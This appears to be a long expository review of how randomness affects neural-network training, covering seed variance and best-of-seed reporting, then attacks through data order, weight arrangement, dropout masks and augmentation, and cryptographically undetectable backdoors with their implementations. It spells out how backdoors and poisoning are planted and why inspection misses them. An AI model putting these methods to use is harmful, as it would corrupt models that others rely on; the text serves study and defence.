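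Heese and colleagues were responding to *On the Effects of Pseudo and Quantum Random Number Generators* (2019), in which Bird, Ekárt and Faria trained 50 networks on each dataset, half with pseudorandom initial weights and half with quantum random ones. The networks with quantum random weights sometimes did better. Antunes cites a gain of 2.82% in classifying recordings of brain activity, but describes the differences as often small and dependent on the dataset.

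Results for dropout are similarly mixed. Koivu, Kakko and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of randomness and node dropout regularization for fitting neural networks*, used five generators to choose the dropout masks in four classification tasks. True random numbers helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Koivu and colleagues suggest that developers try different generators when building a model. But if the best generator varies by dataset, a developer who does this may just be picking the run that did best by chance.

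The main evidence for a general effect is a 2021 study by Huk and colleagues, which found small differences in accuracy between generators, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Antunes and Hill (2024), in *Reproducibility, energy efficiency and performance of pseudorandom number generators in machine learning*, take this to mean that researchers might need to double the margins of error they report. They also call for replication, since few researchers have studied the question.

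Antunes and Hill generated 2³⁹ numbers with each of several generators in Python, NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, and found the statistical quality comparable to that of the original C programs. A developer who keeps the default therefore gets a generator from the bottom half of the table above, where Antunes found no significant differences on any task. The sceptical view holds up well for ordinary accuracy, because a generator has to be very bad to hurt an image classifier and the standard libraries don't use such generators by default. However, the experiments all used small networks, and none involved training a large language model with a weak generator.

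### How much the seed alone changes a model

Even with a perfect generator, two different seeds produce different models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference in language models by repeating all of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The study used ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the data order, and every run took 143,000 steps.

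Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, except for two of the ten largest models, which scored more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. These two were also the only runs whose training error suddenly spiked.

Individual answers varied much more than the averages. The researchers compared each model's answers with those of the first seed using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

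κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and pₑ is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, pₑ is 0.25, so pₒ is 0.625. Two models with nearly the same score that differ only in their seed would then give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, is also sensitive to seeds. According to Antunes, Zhou, Savova and Wang found in a 2025 study that the seed affected both the accuracy of fine-tuned language models and the consistency of their individual predictions, enough that researchers should take it into account.

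In the largest search on image classifiers, David Picard tested up to 10,000 seeds in 2021 on a standard set of small photographs. Most seeds gave similar accuracy, but a few were much better or worse than average. Bertrand and colleagues put the worst-case gap at nearly two percentage points, which can be enough to decide which of two methods looks better in a published comparison.

### Choosing the best of many seeds

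If a researcher tries many seeds and reports the best, the result will be too flattering even though every random number is sound. Suppose the accuracies for different seeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, close to the figure for Antunes' digit runs. The best of several runs will then exceed the average by roughly these amounts:

| Seeds tried | Expected lead of the best over the average |
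|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points |

If two teams test the same method under different names, and one reports the best of 100 seeds while the other reports a single run, the first team's method will appear 1.3 points better on average. An evaluator who reruns the first team's seed can't detect that it was chosen from 100.

Part of the lead is real, because some seeds produce better models. The rest is luck with the particular questions in the test set and disappears on new data. If luck accounts for half of the variance between seeds, about half of the lead will disappear. A developer who just wants a good model can reasonably train several and keep the best, as long as they measure its accuracy on examples they didn't use to choose it.

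Choosing the best seed can mislead even more when the seed also determines which examples go into the test set. If a model is right on 90% of 1,000 examples and is tested on a random 200 of them, its score will vary by a standard deviation of about two points, depending only on which examples are chosen. Picking the best of 100 such splits would raise the score by about five points without changing the model.

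### Why these faults stay hidden

Developers usually watch the loss curve, a graph of the model's error during training. It is good for spotting unstable runs, such as the two outliers in *PolyPythias*, whose random number generators were working properly. Duplicated augmentations don't cause this instability, and they may even make the curve look better, because a model can fit its training examples more easily when they vary less.

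In 2021, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said of the NumPy problem that bugs in deep learning "silently make results slightly worse". A slightly worse result rarely looks like a fault, because the developer doesn't know what the correct program would have scored. An accuracy of 94% instead of 97% could also come from a poor learning rate, too little data or an unlucky seed.

Even a developer who suspects a fault and has a corrected version to compare may need many runs to confirm it. With the usual statistical thresholds (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of runs needed for each version is about

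n ≈ 16 · (σ/d)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and d is the loss in accuracy. If σ is half a point, a loss of half a point takes about 16 runs of each version to detect, and a loss of 0.2 points takes about 100. That is feasible for a digit classifier that trains in minutes. The developer of a large language model can usually afford only one full run, and would have nothing to compare it with.

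## Can an attacker steer a model by controlling only its random choices?

The accidental faults described so far did limited harm because nobody had chosen the random numbers to cause it. An attacker who can choose each number has much more influence. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers attacked training through four kinds of random choice: the order of the examples, the initial weights, the dropout masks and the random alteration of images. In the main attack of each kind, the attacker leaves the dataset on disk and its labels unchanged.

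### Why the order of the data matters

Each training step moves the weights, so the next batch's gradient belongs to a slightly different model. Take two batches with gradients g₁ and g₂ at the starting weights w, and curvatures H₁ and H₂, which measure how fast each gradient changes as the weights move. With a learning rate η, and ignoring terms in η³, the weights after two steps are

batch 1 first: w − η(g₁ + g₂) + η² · H₂g₁

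batch 2 first: w − η(g₁ + g₂) + η² · H₁g₂

Only the last term depends on the order. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) gives the same expansion for a whole pass through the data. The order-dependent part is η² times the sum of Hⱼgₖ over every pair in which batch k comes before batch j.

The order of training examples can affect even a model with a single weight. Suppose one example has the error ½(w − 4)², which pulls the weight towards 4, and another has the error 1.5w², which pulls it towards 0. The total error is lowest at w = 1, where the two pulls cancel. Starting there with a learning rate of 0.1, the first example moves the weight to 1.3 and the second moves it back to 0.91. In the opposite order, the weight goes to 0.7 and then 1.03. If an attacker repeats the first order on every pass, the weight at the end of each pass settles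 at about 0.76 instead of 1. With a learning rate of 0.01 it settles at about 0.98, so the attacker has much less influence when the learning rate is small.

*Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) mathematically analyses training when an attacker chooses the order of the examples, for a class of well-behaved problems. After enough passes over the data, the bound on the error shrinks roughly as 1/K², where K is the number of passes, so the attacker can slow training but can't stop it from converging.

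### Reordering and reshuffling

Shumailov and colleagues' attacker sits between the stored data and the training program, for example in the operating system, the disk or the data-loading software. The attacker needs no access to the model and no advance knowledge of the data. The attack works like this:

1. During the first pass, the attacker delivers the data in its normal random order, keeps a copy, and trains a small model of their own (the surrogate) on the same batches.
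2. From the second pass on, the attacker uses the surrogate to estimate how large the victim's error will be on each item.
3. The attacker sorts the items by this error, for instance from low to high or alternating between the extremes, and delivers them in that order.

Reordering moves whole batches without changing their contents. Reshuffling moves single examples, so each batch fills up with examples of similar difficulty and its gradient becomes a poor estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset.

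The researchers tested both on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and on AG News, a set of news articles to classify by topic. The table gives the best test accuracy in each run, as a range over four ways of sorting.

| Order of the data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordered, first-pass batches replayed | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
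| Reordered, batches redrawn on every pass | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% | 90.1–91.0% |
| Reshuffled, first-pass data replayed | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |
| Reshuffled, data redrawn on every pass | 10.6–35.2% | 56.6–62.4% | 49.7–88.5% |

Reordering looks damaging only in the second row, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by about 12 points. In those runs the attacker replayed the stored pictures from the first pass, including their random crops and rotations, so the model also lost its data augmentation. When the program drew new batches and new augmentations on every pass, accuracy fell by only about one point. Because both the batches and the augmentations changed, we can't tell how much of the 12-point drop came from the order. Training accuracy rose from 95.5% to more than 99% under the attack, as one would expect of a model that memorises a fixed set of pictures, which suggests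 that the lost augmentation mattered a lot.

Reshuffling is much stronger. With replayed data, the image classifiers did best in the first pass, before the attack began, and then fell to roughly the level of guessing. A developer would notice that, so reshuffling is better for ruining a model than for altering it unnoticed. A short attack is harder to trace. In one test, the attacker reordered the batches only during the tenth pass, and the model was still three points behind at the hundredth.

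The experiments provide limited evidence about current models. The main CIFAR-10 runs used Adam, which is still a widely used optimiser, but with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times its usual default. Shumailov and colleagues also tried lower rates and concluded that the attacks need a sufficiently high one. The AG News model was tiny and simply averaged word vectors. Large language models often train on most of their text only once, so an attacker would have no second pass to attack and would need to have ranked the data beforehand.

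### A backdoor from clean data

An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding a mark, called the trigger, to some training pictures and giving them a false label. These pictures affect the model's weights only through their gradient, so a batch of clean pictures with nearly the same gradient should change the weights in nearly the same way.

Shumailov and colleagues turned this into an attack. The attacker privately prepares a marked batch and computes its gradient. The attacker then draws 300 random batches of clean pictures and gives the victim the one whose gradient is closest to that of the marked batch. The researchers first trained an image classifier normally on CIFAR-10, with up to 20 such batches for every 50,000 ordinary examples, and finished with 80 more.

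When the attacker had access to the victim's weights and training used batches of 32, a flag-like trigger across the picture produced the attacker's label 91% of the time, compared with 99.7% after training on real marked data and 11% after normal training. When the attacker used a surrogate model instead, the trigger worked 49% to 68% of the time, depending on the batch size. Success also varied widely with the label the attacker wanted. A less conspicuous trigger of nine white lines worked 34% of the time with access to the weights and 18% without it. On a small text model, a trigger of 50 commas worked 69% of the time with batches of 32 but only 5% with batches of 128.

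The paper also argues mathematically that enough random draws can approximate any gradient if the examples' gradients vary in every direction. That condition fails for most neural networks. The attacked network has more than ten million weights, but the gradients of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures can span at most 50,000 directions. The attack still succeeded, probably because a backdoor needs only a rough match in the directions that matter most. Reaching one exact set of weights is harder. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examines whether a cheat could reproduce someone else's model by reordering real data, and concludes that this is unlikely to succeed.

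This attack also repeats some examples and omits others, whereas simple reordering uses every example once. A developer who logged the examples in each batch could notice the repeats and omissions.

### Ordering 100 digits

A more recent attack, described in *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), changes the position of far fewer examples. It tries to disable units that use the ReLU function, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input is negative for every example, its output is always zero and no gradient passes through it, so it may never recover.

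The attacker needs the model, its error function and the training data. To pick each example, the attacker tries every remaining candidate from a pool of 5,000, measures the sum of the weights in one layer after the update, and keeps the example that gives the smallest sum, because lower weights make negative inputs more likely. The algorithm as described replays the whole sequence for each candidate, so choosing 100 examples takes about 25 million single-example updates, or about 415 passes through the dataset. Saving the model after each choice would cut this to about half a million updates.

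The researchers put the chosen examples at the front of the 60,000 MNIST digits and trained for five passes.

| Examples ordered | Accuracy after one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.96% | 95.93% |
| 20 | 93.02% | 95.39% |
| 50 | 92.73% | 95.67% |
| 75 | 91.95% | 95.27% |
| 100 | 92.06% | 95.04% |

Li and colleagues call the effect modest, and it may partly be chance. Each row comes from a single run. Antunes' digit runs varied with a standard deviation of about 0.47 points. If Li's runs vary as much, two of them would differ by at least 0.89 points by chance nearly one time in five. All four attacked runs finished below the clean one, but they share that one baseline, so a lucky clean run would make all of them look worse. The effect also didn't grow steadily with the number of examples ordered, since ordering 20 had a larger effect than ordering 50. Repeating the test with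 several seeds, and with 100 randomly chosen examples at the front, would show whether the selection matters.

### Arranging the initial weights

An older attack also targets ReLU units, and it doesn't need the training data or their order. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) let the library draw the initial weights as usual, then rearranged them within each layer. The mean, spread and histogram of the weights don't change because the values are the same.

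Consider two layers of two units each, with the weights −2, −1, 1 and 2 in each layer and both inputs equal to 1. The attacker gives the negative weights to the first unit and the positive ones to the second:

unit 1: max(0, −2 − 1) = 0

unit 2: max(0, 1 + 2) = 3

In the next layer, the attacker uses the positive weights to read the dead unit and the negative weights to read the live one:

unit 3: max(0, 1·0 − 1·3) = 0

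unit 4: max(0, 2·0 − 2·3) = 0

Both outputs are zero, as they would be for any positive inputs, so no gradient gets through and neither layer learns.

Complete failure would give the attack away, so the researchers looked for milder versions. Their first attempt put fewer weights out of place, but the networks usually either failed completely or reached normal accuracy after a delay. A second version, which shifts the weights so that a chosen number of units stay alive, gave better control. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, leaving only a few units alive cut accuracy from more than 90% to a little over 50% across 50 seeds. With 12 live units, the network learned as well as usual. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a small image classifier fell from 65% to about 50%.

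A developer who relied on advice from programming forums would probably not find the cause. Grosse and colleagues read the answers to 115 questions about failing networks on popular forums. In most answers, the suggested cause was a bug, the data or the model's design. Only four answers could have led a developer to discover the attack, and only one of those fitted its symptoms. But a developer who suspected dead units could count the units that never produce a positive output, which takes one line of code and a few batches of data.

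The experiments used small networks of an old design. Many current networks have skip connections, which carry the signal past each layer, and activation functions that don't cut off the gradient completely. Both should make it harder to block a network by killing units, but in the paper's tests, changing the optimiser or the activation function didn't remove the vulnerability.

### Choosing which units to drop

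An attacker who controls dropout can make new choices at every step. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) let the attacker choose only the mask. The layer must still drop the expected share of units and scale up the rest correctly, so its output looks valid to anyone who checks it.

Random-looking disruption did little damage. When the researchers always dropped the first half of the examples in a batch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 82.8% to 79.4%. To do more damage, the attacker has to look at what passes through the layer. The table shows results for three attacks that do this on CIFAR-100, with half of the units dropped. Recall is the share of a class's pictures that the model recognises, and precision is the share of its predictions of that class that are right.

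| Attack | Attacker must see | Overall accuracy | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the most active units | The layer's inputs | 60.9% → 1.0% | All classes fail |
| Drop everything from one class | True labels | 60.9% → 59.7% | Recall 80.2% → 0% |
| Set aside some units for one class | True labels | 60.9% → 61.2% | Precision 81.7% → 47.1% |

If an attacker makes dropout drop the most active units, the model loses its strongest signals and learns almost nothing. The attack needs a high dropout rate; at 10%, the models largely recovered.

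The second attack uses dropout to stop the model from learning the target class. If the class makes up 10% of the examples and the dropout rate is 50%, the attacker drops all the units for that class and 44% (0.4/0.9) for the others, which keeps the average rate at 50%. The model never recognises the class. With 100 classes, the overall accuracy hardly changes, but a developer who checked each class separately would notice at once.

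In the third, subtler attack, the attacker sets aside 10% of the layer's units and drops them for nearly every example, letting them train on only a handful of examples from the target class. Those units come to favour that class whatever the input, so the trained model assigns more doubtful cases to it. In a spam filter, this could make the model accept spam as normal mail. On CIFAR-10, training these units on about six examples in the whole run cut precision from 84.6% to 65.1%, while overall accuracy fell by 1.5 points. But these figures compare the attacker's best results from five runs with the average of five normal runs. Yuan and colleagues justify this by noting that an attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best result.

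They also built a version that works without labels. It groups similar activations within a batch and treats the largest group as a class. The attacker can't choose the class, and overall accuracy fell to 73–82% in the 12 runs, so this version is less reliable and easier to notice.

Attacks on dropout don't work on a model trained without it, like the language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. The attacks were tested only on image classifiers, and only on the last dropout layer, where a bias affects the answer most directly.

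### Choosing how to alter the pictures

In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) moved the attack into the code that alters training pictures. Developers often take this code from outside libraries without reading it. Two of the paper's three attacks do more than choose random settings. One rotates or blurs some pictures and changes their labels, and the other uses an image generator that sometimes produces a picture of the wrong class.

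The third attack keeps every picture and label genuine. It uses AugMix, a standard method that applies several chains of simple changes to a picture and blends the results in random proportions, which the attacker replaces with chosen ones. As in the batch-order backdoor, the attacker tries to match the gradient of a batch that carries a trigger. The batch-order attacker only picks the best of 300 random batches, but here the attacker can improve the match gradually by gradient descent. With the paper's settings, each picture has 21 adjustable numbers, so a batch of 128 has 2,688.

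The researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 for ten normal passes and then gave it ten altered batches, using 200 rounds of adjustment to find the proportions. The trigger worked 95.8% of the time with batches of 128 and 84.7% with batches of 32. With the larger batches, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 83.8% to 79.1%, a big enough drop for a developer to notice if they know what accuracy to expect.

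This attacker also had the advantage that the surrogate and the victim were both ResNet-50 networks, while Shumailov and colleagues' surrogates had a different and usually weaker design. Rance and colleagues acknowledge that the search takes noticeable time and that a careful reader of the source code could find it. Code that trains a second neural network could look suspicious in an augmentation function, which ordinarily has no reason to do so.

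### What a bad seed can do

The attacks differ in how much information the attacker needs. Moving the initial weights requires knowing only the shapes of the layers, so a tampered random number library could do it without touching the data. For the other successful attacks, the attacker must see examples, labels, activations or gradients during training, or have copies of them.

None of these attacks works by choosing a seed alone, because a seed gives far too little control. Suppose an attacker can pick any of the 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds for shuffling 60,000 examples. There are about 3.6 billion possibilities for the first two examples, so the attacker can choose roughly those two and must accept whatever follows. Li and colleagues' attack sets the first 100. A seed also gives too little control for the weight attack. Grosse and colleagues give the probability of a hostile arrangement arising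 by chance, which is about one in 10²⁹ for a layer of only 10 by 10 weights, split evenly into small and large ones.

An attacker who controls only the seed can still choose among the outcomes that ordinary training can produce. If the attacker trains copies of the model with 10,000 seeds, the worst copy might lose nearly two points of accuracy, about as much as the best one gains. The attacker has to pay for all 10,000 runs and does little damage.

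Fairness is a better target than overall performance because it varies more. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to predict people's income and measured the gap in error rates between women and men. Across 50 runs that differed only in the shuffling seed, this gap varied widely while overall performance barely changed. Changing only the initial weights had little effect. The gaps in runs with the same shuffling seed but different initial weights rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of about 0.94.

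An attacker with a copy of the dataset could therefore search for a seed that produces a model that treats one group badly, and the result would probably carry over to a victim who uses other initial weights. The victim would have to use the same software and batch size and stop after the expected number of passes through the data, because the gap between groups depends mostly on the most recent updates. Full control of the data order is more dependable. Ganesh and colleagues found that a single pass in a specially designed order could set the accuracy for each group with little effect on overall accuracy, even when the developer was using a method to reduce bias.

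Prabhu and colleagues make a similar distinction when they classify attacks. They list performance, privacy and fairness as targets for an attacker who controls the seed, and add backdoors and false robustness only for an attacker who controls a library or the framework.

### Does such an attacker have easier options?

Someone who can run code inside a training job and read its labels and gradients could also add poisoned examples, change the labels or edit the finished weights. These methods are usually simpler and stronger than controlling the random choices. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding 200 synthetic digits typically caused a drop of 8 to 10 points, about ten times the drop from choosing the order of 100 real ones.

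The same holds for language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds that an attacker doesn't need to poison more documents as the model and dataset grow. The paper also tested the order of the data while fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion weights. Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the training, and further training on clean data reduced its success to nearly zero. In this experiment, the order only strengthened or weakened poison that was already in the data.

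Yuan and colleagues argue that the dropout attack is preferable for three reasons: tampering with the rest of the training program is harder and riskier, a cloud provider could blame the result on bad luck, and an attacker may control only one small component, such as a dropout library on an employee's computer. The first reason is weak, because they concede that their own version took about as much effort as modifying the framework. Their version gives the dropout layer the true labels, which ordinary dropout never needs. They leave open whether the attack could work through the random number generator itself.

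Deniability is a better reason, since any single mask could have come up by chance and few developers record their masks. As an example of the suspicion that can arise, the paper mentions a startup that sued Tencent Cloud in 2019, accusing it of degrading the startup's model, which Tencent denied. But a developer who fixed the seed could detect the tampering by repeating part of the run and comparing the masks. The attacker would also lose deniability if someone found the code, because chance can't explain a function that sorts examples by error or reads labels to choose a mask.

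These attacks make most sense where developers check the training data but not its order. A developer can compare each file with a stored checksum, which would reveal even one altered pixel but wouldn't show that the files were reordered. An attacker may also be unable to change the data, because many services have permission to read a dataset but not to write to it.

Federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send only weight updates to a central server, comes closest to this situation. The server can reject updates that look abnormal, so a dishonest participant who sends false ones risks exclusion. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) describes an attack in which dishonest participants instead train honestly on real examples, but choose the ones with the highest errors. The attacker controlled at most 10% of the participants and needed only to read their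 local data. Against FLTrust, a defence that weights updates by how trustworthy they appear, the attack lowered accuracy by up to 8.98%. Sending false updates would be simpler, but the server checks for those, and each participant already controls the order of their own data.

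## Can a backdoor be hidden in random numbers so that no inspection finds it?

The attacks described so far leave evidence that an inspector could find, such as sorted batches, units that never fire or a dropout function that reads labels, but in theory a dishonest trainer can avoid this. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for one kind of model, a trainer can plant a backdoor by changing only how the program draws one set of random numbers, while keeping the training method and the data exactly as the customer specified. Even an inspector who sees every weight and all the training data can't tell the model from a clean one in a reasonable amount of computing time, if a well-studied mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

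Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for loan decisions. The company could later sell applicants a small change to their application that turns a refusal into an approval.

### Reversing every cosine at once

The model uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap substitute for slower statistical techniques. It turns an input x, a list of D numbers, into m features:

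Φ(x) = cos(2π(Gx + b))

G is a table of m rows, each with D Gaussian random numbers, and b is a list of m random numbers between 0 and 1. Each row g gives one feature of the input x, cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)), where b stands for that row's number in the list and ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and x. The model then computes a weighted sum of the features and answers yes or no according to its sign. Training sets only the weights in this sum and leaves G and b at their random values.

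The backdoor relies on a basic property of the cosine:

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

The attacker picks a secret list of numbers, the key k, and draws every row g so that ⟨g, k⟩ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input x then shifts every ⟨g, x⟩ by that amount. The whole number leaves the cosine unchanged, and the half reverses its sign.

Take the key k = (1, 2), the row g = (0.9, 0.3), the input x = (0.5, −0.5) and b = 0.1. The row's product with the key is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, as required. Its product with the input is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.3, and adding the key raises this to 1.8. The feature changes from

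cos(2π · 0.4) ≈ −0.81

to

cos(2π · 1.9) ≈ +0.81

An ordinary row such as (0.9, 0.1) has a product of 1.1 with the key, and its feature only moves from −1.00 to −0.81.

If every feature changes sign, so does their weighted sum, whatever the weights are. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the data or interfere with how the weights are trained, and training methods designed to resist small input changes give no protection. The sign might stay the same only for inputs whose sum is already very close to zero.

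Because the same key works on every input, anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use it themselves.

### Why the rows look Gaussian

Each row of G is a point in D-dimensional space. Ordinary Gaussian rows form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. The attacker's rows form a similar cloud, but it is split into thin parallel layers at right angles to the key, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

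In this construction, a key that changes ten entries of the input has length 2√10, or about 6.3, so the layers are 1/6.3 ≈ 0.16 apart in a cloud with a standard deviation of 1. Because the layers are this close and the number of points in each follows the usual bell curve, the mean and variance along the key are practically the same as for ordinary rows. A search for directions with unusual variance therefore does not detect the backdoor.

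The layers blur together along any other direction. With this spacing, they appear as a ripple of only about half a percent in the density along a direction five degrees from the key. Almost every direction in a high-dimensional space is much further from the key than that.

### The problem an inspector would have to solve

The security of the backdoor rests on a problem called continuous learning with errors. The solver receives many pairs, each consisting of a Gaussian list y and a number z between 0 and 1. Either every z is random, or every z follows the rule

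z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1)

where u is a secret direction, γ is a fixed scale, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The solver has to say which. Keeping only the lists whose z is close to ½ gives the pancakes.

Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang, who introduced the problem in 2021, proved that a fast solution would also give a fast quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Later work removed the need for a quantum computer. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers is based on lattice problems of this kind. Cryptographers have therefore studied them closely, but nobody has proved that they are hard.

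The proof that the backdoor is undetectable works by contradiction. Suppose a fast program could tell backdoored models from clean ones. Someone could then take rows of unknown origin, use them as G, train the model honestly and run the program on the result. The output would show whether the rows were ordinary or pancakes, which would solve the problem assumed to be hard. The argument covers every fast test of the finished model, including a test of its accuracy, so the backdoored model must be about as accurate as a clean one.

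"Undetectable" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. An inspector with unlimited time could search for the key, and any inspector could read the trainer's code or require the trainer to use random numbers it did not choose. The guarantee is still stronger than the one for the paper's other main construction, which can backdoor any model by adding a hidden check for a digital signature. Nobody can find that backdoor by querying the model, but someone who examines the weights may see the signature check.

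### An implementation with ordinary tools

The 2022 paper did not include a program. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the backdoor in September 2026 using only NumPy and SciPy, a companion library for scientific computing, and described it in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*.

Collins and colleagues drew the rows in two ways. The simpler sampler draws ordinary Gaussian rows and discards those whose product with the key isn't close enough to a half. In the main test, it kept about one candidate in five. With a stricter tolerance and a key covering 32 or more entries, it would need 10 to 100 million candidates to fill a table of 1,200 rows. The second sampler picks a layer at random and then a point within it, so it discards nothing. They had to derive its formula from the cryptographers' definition.

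Their main model had 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a key that changed ten inputs. It was right on 68.8% of examples, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. At first the key reversed only 87% of the model's answers, because the products with the key could differ from 0.5 by up to 0.1 and these errors added up over 1,200 features. Reducing the tolerance to 0.001 fixed this. The table comes from a later set of runs.

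| Sampler | Tolerance | Answers reversed by the real key | By a random key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding | 0.1 | 82.8% | 49.0% |
| Discarding | 0.001 | 99.8% | 48.8% |
| Exact | 0.001 | 99.9% | 50.0% |

Collins and colleagues then compared backdoored and clean models with six statistical tests. Three checked whether the numbers in G followed a bell curve and whether any direction had unusual variance. The other three compared the models' outputs. None found a significant difference at the usual 5% level, although one came close, with a p-value of 0.053. The result didn't change when the key covered up to half the inputs.

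The researchers also ran the tests on pairs of clean models to check that the tests were sensitive enough, and again found no significant differences. This shows only that the tests rarely raise false alarms. To measure sensitivity, they would have needed to run the tests on a model with a planted flaw that the tests should catch.

If a random key reverses about half of the answers, as in the last column of the table, an outsider who can query the model could probably reverse most answers within a few tries. Collins and colleagues, however, treat that column as evidence that the backdoor responds only to its own key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) makes a related criticism of the original construction, which is that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger attacks on the same model than the key provides. The key's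 advantage is that one fixed change works on nearly every input, without any queries.

Collins and colleagues list several things they did not attempt:

- They did not implement the proof that links the backdoor to lattice problems.
- They did not test an inspector who chooses each query in light of earlier answers.
- They did not check whether the backdoor survives further training or a defence that adds noise to the inputs.
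- They did not study whether a customer's records would give the attacker away, since the same change would appear in many unrelated inputs.

### Why passing the tests says little about hardness

The hardness assumption covers every fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet, and six tests are a tiny sample of these. A matrix can pass all six and still be easy to recognise. For example, a matrix generated from the seed 42 would look Gaussian, but anyone could recognise it by trying that seed.

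Anyone who has the key can also tell a backdoored matrix from a clean one by multiplying each row by the key and looking at the part after the decimal point. In a clean matrix these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in a backdoored one they all lie near 0.5. The assumption is that nobody who lacks the key can find its direction, and the six tests don't try to.

The small size of the example is another problem, because the proof concerns what happens as the key gets longer and establishes nothing definite about a key with ten entries. Collins and colleagues compare this to factoring, which is hard for large numbers but easy for small ones, and say they chose their sizes for convenience. A determined attack on the lattice problem might well find a key this short. The experiment still shows that planting the backdoor takes only ordinary programming skills.

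### What happens when the first layer is trained

The theorem depends on G staying fixed, but most modern networks train all their layers. Even small changes to G would damage the backdoor. Suppose training moved each entry of G at random by 0.05, about 5% of its typical size. The product of a row with a key of length 6.3 would then shift by about 0.3, and on average only about 14% of the reversal would survive. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a similar backdoor could survive training of all layers.

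They also sketch a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The attacker draws the random weights from a Gaussian with extra variance along one secret direction that involves only a few input features. Moving an input along this direction tends to raise the hidden units' outputs, which can push their total over the threshold for the other answer. The hidden layer again stays untrained, and only the threshold is tuned.

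This version relies on a different assumption, that no fast algorithm can detect such a sparse direction. Its guarantee is also weaker, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. An inspector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but more slowly than cryptographers normally require.

### Backdoors in deeper networks

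Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to networks with many layers, again by changing only the random numbers in a fixed first layer. This layer multiplies the n inputs by a random matrix A to compress them into m values, where m is smaller than n. The attacker picks a random list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. Later layers therefore receive nearly the same values for the inputs x and x + z.

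This backdoor lets the attacker make a change that barely affects the model's output, whereas the earlier one let a small change reverse the answer. A system that uses the model to compare pictures could then treat two different pictures as a match.

A random matrix with no backdoor also has lists like z, because there are 2ⁿ to choose from, so the backdoored matrix can be almost indistinguishable from it even to an inspector with unlimited computing power. But finding a good list without planting it appears infeasible. With 100 inputs compressed to 10, the planted list gave an output of length 1.6 · 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest output that three search algorithms could find had length 0.03. An honest trainer could use the same method to prove who trained a model.

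The guarantee needs much more compression than the experiments used. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the inspector's advantage is at most √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which gives a bound of 0.57, where 1 means certain detection. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for such sizes to future work. They also acknowledge that the very strong backdoors in their search experiments go beyond what the theorem covers. The theorem also requires that no later layer compress the data, which excludes an ordinary classifier that reduces a picture to ten scores.

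*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on standard image classifiers that changes the weights after training, which requires more access than controlling the random numbers. The attack adds a sparse hidden signal to the final layers and covers it with Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time on three types of network, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

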